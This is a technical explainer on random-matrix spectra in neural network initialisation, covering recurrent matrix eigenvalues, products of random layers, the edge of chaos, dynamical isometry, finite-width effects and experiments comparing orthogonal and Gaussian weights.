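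Some vectors grow at first in this system too. The rate at which the length of u changes depends only on the symmetric part of W, (W + Wᵀ)/2. When g = 1, the eigenvalues of this part extend to √2, so some unit vectors start to grow at a rate of 0.41. For any gain between 0.71 and 1, all the modes of a large system decay, but some vectors still grow at first. Gudowska-Nowak and colleagues point out that this can matter in a nonlinear network, because the early growth may carry the state out of the region where the linear approximation holds.

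### The long run

For a fixed matrix W, the k-th root of the Frobenius norm of Wᵏ tends to the spectral radius as k grows, whatever the eigenvectors are. At width 1000 this radius usually lies between 0.99 and 1.05, and the Gumbel formula for the spectral radius gives only about a one in five chance that it is below 1. Over 1000 passes, a radius of 0.99 multiplies the signal by about 4 × 10⁻⁵ and a radius of 1.05 by about 10²¹, apart from a factor that depends on the eigenvectors.

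Differences between draws become important slightly later than the growth of the mean. Seleznova and Dörnemann prove that the relative variance of the average squared length, from one complex Gaussian matrix to another, becomes of order 1 when k² is close to (n/2)(ln n − ln ln n). For k between √n and this scale, the mean grows without limit as n increases, but almost every matrix stays close to it. At width 1000 the scale is k ≈ 50, so much of the mean of 14.2 at 100 passes comes from a minority of matrices with unusually large radii.

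Few eigenvalues are large enough to preserve a signal for long. Each pass multiplies the size of a signal's component along an eigenvector by |λ|, so the component keeps at least 1/e of its size after 100 passes only if |λ| ≥ e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.990. If the eigenvalues fill the unit disk evenly, 2 per cent of them lie beyond that radius. At width 1000 this is 20 eigenvalues, or about 25 if we allow for the blurred rim. For 1000 passes, the share is 0.2 per cent. At g = 0.9, even the slowest-decaying component falls to 1/e of its size within about 10 passes.

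### Chaos and vanishing gradients

An activation function such as tanh limits the growth of the state, so a recurrent network with a large gain g need not explode. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in Random Neural Networks*, studied a continuous-time network in which each unit's activity decays at rate 1 and receives a weighted sum of the tanh of the others' activities. In the limit of infinite width, activity decays to zero if g < 1, and the network becomes chaotic if g > 1.

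Near zero, tanh is almost linear, so small activity follows the equation of Chalker and Mehlig, with W − I as its matrix. The silent state is stable when no eigenvalue of W has a real part above 1, which for a large matrix means g < 1. At g = 1.5, about 11 per cent of the eigenvalues have real parts above 1. Activity grows along the corresponding directions until tanh flattens out, and in a large network it never settles down.

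Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013), in *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*, based their gradient conditions on norms instead. Going back one step multiplies the gradient by the transpose of W and by the slopes of the activation function. If no slope exceeds γ, this multiplies the gradient's length by at most γ times the largest singular value of W. Gradients therefore vanish if this singular value is below 1/γ, and can explode only if it is above 1/γ.

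For tanh, γ = 1. A large random matrix has a spectral norm of 2g, so the norm condition guarantees vanishing gradients only for g < ½. But in a linear network, gradients also vanish in the long run for g between ½ and 1, because the spectral radius is below 1. The condition misses this range because the matrix is non-normal and can stretch a gradient for a few steps before shrinking it. The condition therefore guarantees shrinking over any number of steps, but is stricter than necessary for long sequences. The same paper proposed clipping for exploding gradients, which scales a gradient down when its norm exceeds a threshold.

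### Starting with eigenvalues near the rim

Initialising a recurrent network with an orthogonal matrix can avoid both the fast decay caused by the inner eigenvalues and the growth caused by the outermost ones. All the eigenvalues of an orthogonal matrix lie on the unit circle, and in a linear recurrence the matrix preserves the length of every vector for any number of steps. Bar and colleagues note that training can easily destroy this property, and that orthogonal matrices may not be the best choice for memory.

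*A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units* (Le, Jaitly and Hinton, 2015) starts the recurrent weight matrix of a ReLU network at the identity or a multiple of it. Every eigenvalue of the identity is 1, and multiplying by it leaves the state unchanged. ReLU also leaves nonnegative numbers unchanged, so a nonnegative state stays the same until a new input arrives.

Bar and colleagues kept the Gaussian matrix and reduced its gain slightly, so that the spectral radius falls below 1 in about 86 per cent of draws. Their formula gives g = 0.967 for real weights at width 1000. The cost is a shorter memory, since an eigenvalue on the old rim now loses a factor of e in about 30 steps. They tested linear recurrent networks on three tasks with sequences of 2,000 to 8,000 steps:

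| Starting matrix | Images, pixel by pixel | Film reviews | Nested arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier, g = 1 | failed to train | failed to train | failed to train |
| Gaussian, g = 0.71 | 76.4% | 88.7% | 46.2% |
| Gaussian, rescaled | 81.5% | 87.6% | 47.5% |

The rescaled matrix was clearly better only on the images. On the film reviews, the smaller gain did slightly better, so getting as close as possible to the rim isn't always best.

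The failure at g = 1 doesn't seem to be universal. Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, trained a dense linear recurrence with Xavier weights to 72.2 per cent accuracy on the same image data. Their sequences had 1,024 steps, while those of Bar and colleagues had about 3,000, and tripling the number of steps cubes the growth caused by an eigenvalue outside the disk.

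Orvieto and colleagues then replaced the dense matrix with a diagonal one, in a design they called the Linear Recurrent Unit. If W = PΛP⁻¹, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, a network with Λ in place of W computes the same outputs, provided that its input and output matrices absorb P⁻¹ and P. But they drew the input and output matrices independently. The diagonal network therefore starts with the eigenvalues of a Xavier-initialised matrix but not its eigenvector overlaps, and its typical signal fades like 1/(k + 1) instead of keeping its length.

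They compensated by drawing the eigenvalues evenly from a ring. The squared modulus is then uniform between r_min² and r_max², and the angle is uniform around the circle. For example, a ring from 0.9 to 0.999 places 9.5 per cent of the eigenvalues beyond 0.99, compared with 2 per cent for the full disk. Because the matrix is diagonal, they could also easily parameterise the moduli to stay below 1 throughout training.

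Tuning the ring improved accuracy only slightly. On the image task, it raised the accuracy of the diagonal network with stable moduli from 87.2 to 88.1 per cent. On Pathfinder, a task about connected paths in an image, it raised accuracy from 93.5 to 94.4 per cent. Enforcing stability made a much larger difference on Pathfinder, where the same network without it reached only 65.4 per cent.

With the ring alone, the network stayed at chance level on Path-X, a version with 16,000 steps. Eigenvalues near the rim let a component remember for longer, but they also let its state accumulate inputs. With random inputs, the state's mean square settles at 1/(1 − |λ|²) times that of one input, or about 50 times for a modulus of 0.99. Orvieto and colleagues cancelled this factor by scaling the inputs to each component by √(1 − |λ|²). They also restricted the starting angles, which affect what a component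 can learn, to between 0 and π/10 so that the components oscillated more slowly. With both changes, the network reached 94.2 per cent.

In *Recurrent neural networks*, Zucchet and Orvieto (2024) start from a Gaussian matrix, compute its eigenvalues and move their moduli between a chosen minimum ν₀ and 1, keeping conjugate pairs together. With ν₀ = 0.99, every component of the signal would keep at least 1/e of its size for about 100 steps.

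State-space models, which are recurrent networks derived from differential equations, usually don't draw their eigenvalues from a random matrix. In one common choice described by Orvieto and colleagues, the n-th eigenvalue is exp(Δ(−½ + iπn)), where Δ is a step size. All the eigenvalues then lie on a circle of radius e^(−Δ/2), which is about 0.995 for Δ = 0.01. Bar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that recent state-space models still used a constrained recurrent matrix with a spectrum fixed in advance. In 2026, Seleznova described complex weights as standard in modern linear recurrent models because complex eigenvalues conveniently represent oscillations.

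## What happens to the spectrum when many random layers are multiplied?

A feedforward network multiplies its signal by a different weight matrix at every layer. Without activation functions, a network of depth L maps an input x to W_L⋯W₂W₁x. We assume every layer has width n and gain g = 1 unless we say otherwise. The product of these matrices has many eigenvalues near zero, although the individual matrices do not.

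### The eigenvalues of a product

Let u be a random point spread evenly over the unit disk. The eigenvalues of one large weight matrix are distributed like u, and those of a product of L independent matrices are distributed like uᴸ. Burda, Janik and Waclaw (2009), in *Spectrum of the Product of Independent Random Gaussian Matrices*, derived this for Gaussian weights and conjectured that it holds for other weight distributions. O'Rourke and Soshnikov (2010), in *Products of Independent Non-Hermitian Random Matrices*, proved it for independent weights with a finite moment of order slightly above 2. *On the Asymptotic Spectrum of Products of Independent Random Matrices* (2010) reaches the same law for the average spectrum.

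Taking the L-th power leaves the rim of the disk where it is and pulls everything else inwards. The point uᴸ lies within r of zero when |u| is at most r^(1/L), so the share of eigenvalues within r of zero is

r^(2/L).

The share of eigenvalues within r = 0.1 of zero is 1 per cent for one matrix, 10 per cent for a product of two and 63 per cent for a product of ten. Half the eigenvalues of a ten-layer product lie within 0.031 of zero. If the layers have different gains, the radius of the disk is the product of the gains. The product of ten linear layers with PyTorch's default gain of 0.577 therefore has all its eigenvalues within about 0.004 of zero.

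The proof uses a trick that turns the product into a single larger matrix. For three layers, Burda and colleagues place W₁, W₂ and W₃ in a 3n by 3n matrix Y made of nine blocks. W₁ goes in row 1 and column 2, W₂ in row 2 and column 3, W₃ in row 3 and column 1, and the other blocks are zero. Multiplying Y by itself three times gives a matrix with only three nonzero blocks, which sit on the diagonal:

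W₁W₂W₃, W₂W₃W₁ and W₃W₁W₂.

The three diagonal blocks of Y³ are W₁W₂W₃, W₂W₃W₁ and W₃W₁W₂. They have the same eigenvalues, because AB and BA always do. The cubes of the 3n eigenvalues of Y are therefore the n eigenvalues of W₁W₂W₃, each repeated three times. Every row and column of Y has the same total variance, 1, and O'Rourke and Soshnikov prove that Y obeys the circular law even though most of its entries are zero. For large n, the eigenvalues of W₁W₂W₃ are therefore distributed like the cubes of points spread evenly over the unit disk.

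The result depends very little on the individual factors. Burda and colleagues found the same density for products of symmetric Gaussian matrices, whose own eigenvalues all lie on the real line. The limit is also the same whether the layers have separate matrices or share one. If they share W, the product is Wᴸ, and its eigenvalues are λᴸ for each eigenvalue λ of W, so they again follow the distribution of the L-th power of a uniform random point in the disk. However, the mean squared length of a vector passed through the layers grows after about √n steps if they share a matrix, but not if each has its own.

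Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, computed the eigenvalues of 500 products of Gaussian matrices of width 1000 at each depth. They plotted them in a histogram over the complex plane with bins of width 0.1, but left out the bin at the origin because it would have dwarfed the others. It held 32 per cent of the eigenvalues in one plot and 94 per cent in another. A disk with the same area as this bin has radius 0.056, and for a product of L matrices it would hold a fraction 0.056^(2/L) of the eigenvalues, which is 32 per cent for L = 5 and 94 per cent for L = 100. For a single matrix, the bin would hold only 0.3 per cent.

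Wider intermediate layers weaken the crowding. Dees and colleagues quote a theorem for complex Gaussian matrices in which the layers start at a narrow width n, pass through wider layers, and return to n. If the j-th intermediate layer is αⱼ times as wide as the narrow one and the weights have variance 1/(number of inputs), the squared moduli are distributed like

U × ∏ (1 − (1 − U)/αⱼ),

where U is uniform between 0 and 1. With ten matrices of equal width, the median modulus is 0.031. If the nine intermediate layers are four times as wide, it rises to 0.39.

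Dees and colleagues compared this formula with untrained autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. Each had eight weight matrices with PyTorch's default weights. For a narrow layer of 20 units, the formula gives a largest modulus of 0.012 and a median of 0.0046. (They print 0.0066 for the median because they left out a factor of ½ when computing its square.) The measured eigenvalues were generally smaller than predicted. This is expected because the formula omits the ReLUs, each of which roughly halves the mean square of the signal.

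### The singular values of a product

The singular values of the product also concentrate near zero. Determinants multiply, so the geometric mean of the product's singular values equals the layers' geometric means multiplied together. Each layer's geometric mean is e^(−1/2), so for L layers the result is e^(−L/2), or 0.0067 for ten layers. But the mean square of the product's singular values stays at 1, because each layer preserves the mean squared length of a vector. For both to hold, a few singular values must be large and most very small.

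We can measure this spread with the average of s⁴, which is 2 for one matrix. That value came from counting products of four weights in which the weights match in pairs, which happens if the two paths start at the same input unit or end at the same output unit. In a network with L layers of weights, the paths can meet at any of the L + 1 layers of units, counting the input and the output, so the average of s⁴ is L + 1. Subtracting the squared mean of s², which is 1, gives a variance of L for the squared singular values. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) gives the same result.

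This gives an estimate of how many directions still matter. If k singular values were equal and all the others were zero, then (Σs²)²/Σs⁴ would equal k. For the product, this ratio is

n²/(n(L + 1)) = n/(L + 1).

At width 1000, a ten-layer product has about 91 effective directions and a hundred-layer product about 10.

Pennington and colleagues also give the largest squared singular value, which is (L + 1)^(L+1)/Lᴸ, or about eL for large L. For L = 10 it is 28.5, so the product can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 5.3. Each layer alone can stretch some vector by a factor of 2, but the maximum for the product is far below 2¹⁰ = 1024 because each layer's most stretched direction is random relative to the next layer's.

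| Depth L | Eigenvalues within 0.1 of zero | Singular values below 0.1 | Largest singular value | Effective directions at n = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% | 2.0 | 500 |
| 5 | 40% | 41% | 3.9 | 167 |
| 10 | 63% | 60% | 5.3 | 91 |
| 100 | 95% | 93% | 16.5 | 10 |

The table assumes that the width is much greater than the depth. At L = 10, 41 per cent of the singular values are below 0.01 and only 15 per cent are above 1. The product still preserves the length of a typical vector, but it does so by strongly stretching a few components and nearly deleting the rest. Saxe and colleagues call such products amplifying projections. The largest eigenvalue modulus stays near 1 while the largest singular value grows like √(eL), so the product becomes increasingly non-normal with depth.

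Volumes explain why most singular values shrink. The product of the k largest singular values is the most by which the matrix can stretch a k-dimensional volume. When a random layer acts on k perpendicular unit vectors, the first keeps a mean squared length of 1. The part of the second that is perpendicular to the first has mean squared length 1 − 1/n, since one direction is already taken, and the part of the k-th that is perpendicular to all the earlier ones has 1 − (k − 1)/n. Each layer repeats this, so after many layers the k-th largest singular value is roughly

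(1 − k/n)^(L/2).

Hanin and Jiang (2025) prove in *Global Universality of Singular Values in Products of Many Large Random Matrices* that, if s is a singular value of a product of L layers, the values s^(2/L) are nearly uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when depth and width are both large, whatever their ratio. The share of singular values below r is then r^(2/L), the same as for the eigenvalue moduli, which is why the two columns of the table nearly agree. The theorem requires the weight distribution to have a finite fourth moment and a bounded density, so it covers Gaussian and uniform weights. It excludes random-sign weights, because a deep enough product of sign matrices will contain a singular one.

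By this formula, the median singular value of a hundred-layer product is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, close to the relative precision of double-precision arithmetic. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) reports this effect in networks with sine activation functions. When the weights were Gaussian, part of the spectrum clustered near machine precision.

### Activation functions and the critical gain

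With activation functions, the matrix that matters is the input-output Jacobian, which is the Jacobian of the whole network and not of one layer. By the chain rule,

J = D_L W_L ⋯ D₂W₂ D₁W₁,

where Dₗ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of the activation function φ at each unit of layer l. J describes how the network transmits a small change in the input, and its transpose describes how gradients travel back.

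In a wide network, the weighted sums in a layer are approximately Gaussian. If the biases (constants added to the sums) are random with variance σ_b², the variance q of the sums changes from layer to layer as

q → g² × average of φ(√q z)² + σ_b²,

where z is a standard Gaussian variable. In many networks q settles within a few layers at a fixed value q*. The mean squared singular value of one factor DW is then

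χ = g² × average of φ′(√q* z)²,

and the mean squared singular value of J is χᴸ. At χ = 0.9, fifty layers reduce it to 0.005, and at χ = 1.1 they raise it to 117.

The same number, χ, also determines what happens to two different inputs as they pass through the network. *Activation Function Design for Deep Networks* (Murray, Abrol and Tanner, 2021) describes a map from the correlation between two signals in one layer to their correlation in the next. Identical signals stay identical, so a correlation of 1 is always a fixed point, and χ is the slope of the map there. If χ < 1, the network is in the ordered phase. Any two inputs become more alike at every layer until the output hardly depends on the input, and gradients vanish. If χ > 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, where even small differences between inputs grow and gradients explode. The boundary χ = 1 is called the edge of chaos,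 and an initialisation on it is called critical. Two inputs still become alike there, but much more slowly, with the gap between their correlation and 1 shrinking like 1/l² at layer l for ReLU and like 1/l for smooth functions such as tanh.

The critical settings differ between activation functions:

- In a linear network every slope is 1, so χ = g². The only critical point is g = 1 without biases, because any bias would make q grow at every layer.
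- For ReLU, χ = g²/2 whatever q is, so the only critical point is He's gain, √2, again without biases.
- For tanh, there is a whole critical curve. It starts at g = 1 with no biases, where q* = 0, and larger gains need larger biases. Pennington and colleagues use the points g² = 1.05 with σ_b² = 0.00002 and g² = 2 with σ_b² = 0.104.

PyTorch's default gain of 0.577 gives χ = 1/6 for ReLU, so ten layers reduce the mean squared singular value to 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. Its recommended gain for tanh, 5/3, puts the network in the chaotic phase if the biases are zero. Solving for q* gives about 1.18 and χ ≈ 1.21, so the mean squared singular value grows by a factor of about 7 over ten layers and roughly 14,000 over fifty.

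*On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows the three cases in networks of width 256 given an image of a handwritten digit. The norm of the Jacobian shrank exponentially with depth for g² = 0.5 and grew exponentially for g² = 4. At the critical value g² = 2, it still grew, but more slowly than exponentially. This is the same slow growth of the largest singular value seen in linear networks.

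### Computing the whole spectrum

Critical initialisation fixes only the mean of the squared singular values. Pennington and colleagues calculate their full distribution with free probability, a theory of large random matrices whose eigenvectors point in unrelated directions. The theory uses the S-transform to represent each matrix's spectrum as a function. Multiplying these functions gives the S-transform of the matrices' product, which determines its spectrum.

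Let mₖ be the average k-th power of the squared singular values of a matrix. The function M(x) = m₁/x + m₂/x² + … contains all these averages, and M⁻¹ is its inverse function. The S-transform is

S(z) = (1 + z)/(z M⁻¹(z)).

For activation functions whose slope is always 0 or 1, such as ReLU, the calculation has four steps. We write p for the share of units with slope 1.

1. Find the S-transform of the weights. It is 1/(g²(1 + z)) for Gaussian weights.
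2. Find the S-transform of the squared slopes, which is (1 + z)/(z + p).
3. Multiply both over all L layers. The factors 1 + z cancel, which leaves 1/(g²(z + p))ᴸ.
4. Convert this back to M⁻¹(z) = g²ᴸ(z + p)ᴸ(1 + z)/z, from which the density follows numerically.

For small z, M⁻¹(z) is approximately m₁/z + m₂/m₁. Comparing coefficients gives m₁ = (g²p)ᴸ = χᴸ. At χ = 1, m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 1 + L/p, so the variance of the squared singular values is L/p. This is L for a linear network (p = 1), which agrees with the count of paths, and 2L for ReLU (p = ½).

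The largest squared singular value is the minimum of M⁻¹(z) over positive z. For a linear network with L layers, M⁻¹(z) = (1 + z)^(L+1)/z, which is smallest at z = 1/L, where it equals (L + 1)^(L+1)/Lᴸ. For ten ReLU layers with He weights, the minimum is 54, so the largest singular value is 7.4, compared with 5.3 for ten linear layers.

### Dynamical isometry

Saxe and colleagues proposed a stricter condition than χ = 1, called dynamical isometry, which requires as many singular values of the Jacobian as possible to lie close to one common value. The network then scales signals and gradients by about the same factor in every direction, whereas χ = 1 preserves their strength only on average over directions.

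Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, give a general formula for how far a critical network is from this condition. The variance of the squared singular values of J is

L × (a + b).

Here a is the variance of the squared slopes divided by the square of their mean, and b is the same ratio for the squared singular values of one weight matrix. Neither can be negative, so later layers cannot remove the spread that earlier layers add.

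For Gaussian and uniform weights, b = 1 at any gain, because the squared singular values of a Xavier matrix have mean 1 and variance 1. The variance for L layers is therefore at least L whatever the activation function, so neither kind of weights can give dynamical isometry in a deep network. The variance stays bounded as depth grows only if b = 0, which means that all the singular values of W are equal and W is an orthogonal matrix times a constant.

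| Critical network of depth L | Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | L | 0 |
| ReLU | 2L | L |
| tanh, g² = 1.05 | 1.004L | 0.004L |

If every layer of a linear network has orthogonal weights, the product of the layers is also orthogonal, so all its singular values are exactly 1 at any depth.

This fails for ReLU because it sets half the slopes to zero. The squared slopes have mean ½ and variance ¼, so a = 1 whatever the gain or bias. An orthogonal ReLU network has about the same spread as a linear Gaussian network. At ten layers, the largest squared singular value is 25.8 for the orthogonal ReLU network and 28.5 for the linear Gaussian network.

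For tanh, we can make a as small as we like by moving along the critical curve towards g = 1. The signals then become small and stay on the nearly straight part of the function, where almost all slopes are close to 1. At g² = 1.05, q* is about 0.026 and a is 0.0043, so over 100 layers the variance is 0.43 with orthogonal weights and 100.43 with Gaussian ones. For small q*, a is approximately 8q*², so keeping the variance constant with orthogonal weights requires reducing q* in proportion to 1/√L as the depth L grows.

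Saxe and colleagues studied the effect of the gain g in a network of 100 layers with 1000 units each, orthogonal weights and a saturating activation function. When g was below 1, the singular values of the Jacobian were extremely small, and when g was above 1, they spread out unevenly. At g = 1, a sizeable share of the singular values stayed at a moderate size through all 100 layers.

If q* shrinks with depth in this way, the singular values settle into a fixed distribution. Pennington and colleagues identified two such distributions in 2018. When the squared singular values have variance ¼, activation functions with slopes of 0 or 1 give a spike at 1.13 and a continuous part that ends at 0.82, while smooth functions give a continuous spread from 0.57 to 1.56. Moving ReLU's corner from 0 to −½, so that the function is straight around zero, is enough to put it in the first group, so ReLU's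 difficulty comes from the position of its corner rather than the corner itself.

Murray and colleagues object to shrinking the biases towards zero because the signals usually shrink towards zero with depth as well, and because moderately small biases worked better than tiny ones in their experiments. They design bounded activation functions that are exactly linear over an interval around zero. For these functions, they prove that the variance of the squared singular values is small whenever the bias variance is small relative to the squared width of the interval. A network can therefore approach isometry with larger biases if the interval is wide enough, but it still needs orthogonal weights.

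### Finite width

The results so far assume that the width is much larger than the depth. When it isn't, the squared length of a signal, averaged over random networks, can stay at 1 while the length in almost every network falls towards zero.

Suppose each layer multiplies a signal's squared length by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The mean factor is 1, but multiplying by both gives only 0.75. After many layers, the signal has nearly vanished in most networks, and a few networks with enormous signals keep the mean overall factor at 1.

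In a linear Gaussian network, each layer multiplies a vector's squared length by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/n. The logarithm of this factor has mean about −1/n, so the logarithm of the product over L layers has mean about −L/n and variance about 2L/n. With ReLU and He weights, the variance of each factor rises to 5/n because the number of active units also varies, and the mean of its logarithm is about −5/(2n). Both results depend on depth and width only through L/n.

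| Depth divided by width | Typical squared length, linear | Typical squared length, ReLU | Mean fourth power of length, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 150 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.007 | 22,000 |

The mean squared length is 1 in every row. Ten layers of width 1000 barely change the typical squared length, but a ReLU network with 100 layers of width 100 typically reduces it to 8 per cent of its initial value.

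Grzejdziak (2023), in *Vanishing Empirical Variance in Randomly Initialized Networks*, proves a version of this for ReLU and leaky ReLU networks with He weights and bounded width. In his recursion, the fourth power of the outputs grows by a factor of about 1 + 5/n per layer for Gaussian weights. The factor is the same for uniform weights, up to terms of order 1/n², so the fluctuations hardly depend on the shape of the weight distribution. As depth grows, the variance of the outputs on any fixed set of inputs tends to zero in probability, although the variance over all draws of the weights stays constant.

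The largest singular value eventually shrinks too. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (Haas, Gatine and colleagues, 2026) derives the rate at which each singular value grows or decays per layer when the width n is fixed and the depth goes to infinity. The formula covers layers whose units are switched off at random, as a stand-in for ReLU. The logarithm of the largest singular value changes by about −1/(2n) per layer if no units are off, and by about −5/(4n) if half are off and the weights have He's variance. A typical vector shrinks at the same rates.

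Over very many layers, the largest singular value exceeds the typical stretch by a constant factor of about 1.9√n. (Haas and colleagues give this correction the opposite sign, which would make the largest singular value smaller than the typical stretch.) In a linear network, the largest singular value grows like √(eL) at first, reaches order √n when the depth is comparable to the width, and then decays. For n = 100 and L = 1000 it is typically about 0.13, so the network shrinks every input.

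Depth divided by width also determines whether individual singular values separate. In a linear Gaussian network of width n, the logarithms of the two largest singular values drift apart by about 1/(2n) per layer, so after L layers the gap is about L/(2n). Each logarithm also fluctuates randomly by about √(L/(2n)). When L is much smaller than n, the fluctuations exceed the drift, and neighbouring singular values stay similar in size, kept apart mainly by their mutual repulsion. The singular values separate when L is much larger than n, because the drift then exceeds the fluctuations.

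*Local Statistics of Singular Values for Products of Truncated Unitary Matrices* (2025) proves that such a transition exists for products of blocks cut from random unitary matrices. As the ratio of depth to width tends to infinity, the logarithm of each singular value follows its own bell curve, while a different pattern holds at intermediate ratios. Hanin and Jiang note that the spacing depends on the ratio in the same way for complex Gaussian weights. When they wrote, it was not known whether this also holds for other weight distributions.

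In a linear network ten times as deep as it is wide, the largest singular value of the product of the weight matrices is typically about e⁵, or 150, times the second largest. The product is then nearly rank one, so nearly every input comes out along the same line.

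## Does the shape of the starting spectrum change how well a network trains?

The shape of the starting spectrum can greatly affect how fast a network trains if the network is deep compared with its width and has no normalisation layers or skip connections. In very wide networks trained with small steps, it makes almost no difference. Most of the evidence comes from comparing Gaussian or uniform weights with orthogonal ones at the same gain. Both preserve the mean squared length of a signal, but only orthogonal weights keep all the singular values of the product of the layers' weight matrices equal.

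### Linear networks on handwritten digits

Saxe and colleagues made this comparison in 2013 by training linear networks on the 50,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The networks had 1000 units in each hidden layer and came in fifteen depths, from 3 to 100 layers, counting the input and output. At each depth they tried twenty learning rates, which set the size of each training step, between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴. They kept the rate that brought the training error below a fixed threshold in the fewest steps.

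Saxe and colleagues found that the number of training steps grew with depth when networks started from the uniform weights of Glorot and Bengio, but stayed flat up to 100 layers when they started from random orthogonal matrices. The gap was modest at around six layers, the usual depth of large applications at the time. Networks whose layers had first learned, one at a time, to reproduce their own inputs trained as fast as the orthogonal networks.

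The experiment measures training speed, not final quality. A linear network of any depth can only compute a linear function of the pixels, and the threshold error was far higher than nonlinear networks achieve on the same images.

### Why small singular values slow gradient descent

The simplest case is a linear network with L weight matrices whose singular directions line up from layer to layer. Each input pattern then passes through its own chain of numbers a₁, …, a_L, and the network multiplies it by u = a₁a₂⋯a_L. Training should bring u to some target s. If the error is (s − u)²/2, gradient descent changes each aᵢ at a rate proportional to (s − u)u/aᵢ. When all the aᵢ are equal, u itself changes at a rate proportional to

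L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u).

For a single layer, the exponent 2 − 2/L is 0, so the starting value of u hardly matters. For a deep network, the exponent is close to 2, and a pattern that starts at u = 0.01 at first learns about ten thousand times more slowly than one that starts near 1. The factor L doesn't compensate, because the curvature of the error near the solution also grows in proportion to L, and the learning rate has to shrink like 1/L to keep training stable. Saxe and colleagues found this scaling in the best learning rates of their MNIST networks.

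The table gives the time u takes to reach half its target when s = 1 and the learning rate is proportional to 1/L. One unit is the time a single layer takes to close 63 per cent of the gap.

| Starting value of u | One layer | Two layers | Very many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.68 | 4.6 | 103 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 6.9 | 1,005 |

A deep network therefore learns quickly only if u starts at a moderate size. In a product of ten large Gaussian matrices, 41 per cent of the singular values are below 0.01, while in a product of orthogonal matrices all the singular values equal 1. However, the singular directions of independent random layers aren't aligned, so the table is only a guide to real networks.

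Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020), in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, use a matrix that describes the general case. A layer can help to correct an error only if the input reaches it from below and the error signal reaches it from above. For an input x and an error along the output direction y, the speed of correction is the sum over all layers i of

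|Wᵢ₋₁⋯W₁x|² × |Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ⋯W_Lᵀy|².

With orthogonal weights of gain 1 and unit vectors x and y, every term is 1, so the speed is L for every input and every error. With Gaussian weights, the speed depends on the direction. The fastest error component limits the learning rate, because larger steps would overshoot it, and the slowest then determines how long training takes.

A product of 100 Gaussian matrices of width 1000 has only about 10 effective directions. Images of digits vary in far more than 10, so most of the differences between them barely get through the network before training.

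### Proofs for deep linear networks

Hu and colleagues proved that, in deep linear networks initialised with orthogonal weights and trained on squared error, gradient descent reduces the error by at least a fixed factor at every step if the hidden layers are wide enough. The necessary width depends on the data, the number of outputs and the size of the target matrix, but not on the depth L. With a suitable learning rate of order 1/L, the factor per step is the same, up to constants, as for a single-layer network.

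The proof has to show that the good starting spectrum survives training. At the start, every product of consecutive hidden layers stretches all vectors equally. As long as the error keeps falling by a fixed factor per step, the gradients shrink quickly, and the total distance that each layer moves is at most of order 1/L. For width m, the combined relative change of L layers is then at most about

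(1 + c/(L√m))ᴸ − 1,

where c depends on the data but not on L. This is less than 0.1 once m is large enough, whatever the depth. The singular values of the partial products therefore stay within 10 per cent of their starting values, which keeps the error falling.

Hu and colleagues proved that training from Gaussian weights can fail for an extremely long time. Suppose a network has L layers, none wider than about L^(1−γ), where 0 < γ ≤ 1. With probability at least 0.9, the error then stays between 0.4 and 0.6 times the sum of the squared target outputs for a number of steps that grows exponentially in L^γ. A network that always outputs zero has an error of 0.5 times that sum, so the network learns practically nothing in that time.

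This happens because each Gaussian layer shrinks the typical length of a signal by a relative amount of order 1/n. Over a tenth of the layers or more, the shrinkage makes the partial product exponentially small in L^γ. Every layer has a long stretch of layers above or below it, so all the gradients are exponentially small too.

Simon Du and Wei Hu had already proved in 2019 that Gaussian weights train efficiently if the width exceeds a multiple of the depth, up to logarithmic factors. Together, the two results show that the necessary width grows almost in proportion to the depth. The multiple in Du and Hu's theorem includes the rank of the data, the number of outputs and the cube of the data's condition number. For MNIST this multiple would be far above 10, so the theorem is consistent with the slow learning that Saxe and colleagues saw at width 1000 and depth 100.

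Hu and colleagues tested the prediction on a synthetic problem with 1024 inputs and 10 outputs, using widths from 10 to 1000 and depths from 1 to 700. The width a network needed to learn within 10,000 steps was proportional to its depth for Gaussian weights, but roughly the same at every depth for orthogonal weights.

### Nonlinear networks at criticality

Pennington and colleagues tested in 2017 whether the advantage carries over to networks with activation functions. All their networks were critical (χ = 1), so any difference in training would come from the spread of the Jacobian's singular values or from the activation function. They trained networks with 200 layers of width 400 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For every combination of activation function, weights and optimiser, they searched for the best learning rate and averaged over 30 networks, each trained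 for 100,000 steps.

The variance formula for wide critical networks shows how much the starting spectra differed. At depth 200, the variance of the squared singular values is:

| Network | Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, g² = 1.05 | 201 | 0.9 |
| tanh, g² = 2 | 298 | 98 |
| ReLU, g² = 2 | 400 | 200 |

Orthogonal weights clearly sped up learning for tanh with g² = 1.05, where they reduce the variance more than two hundredfold. For the other two networks, the difference between orthogonal and Gaussian weights was small. The fastest network, orthogonal tanh with g² = 1.05, learned several orders of magnitude faster than the slowest ReLU network. The networks ranked in the same order with plain stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, and with its refinements momentum, RMSProp and Adam. For tanh with g² = 1.05, the choice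 between orthogonal and Gaussian weights mattered much more than the choice of optimiser.

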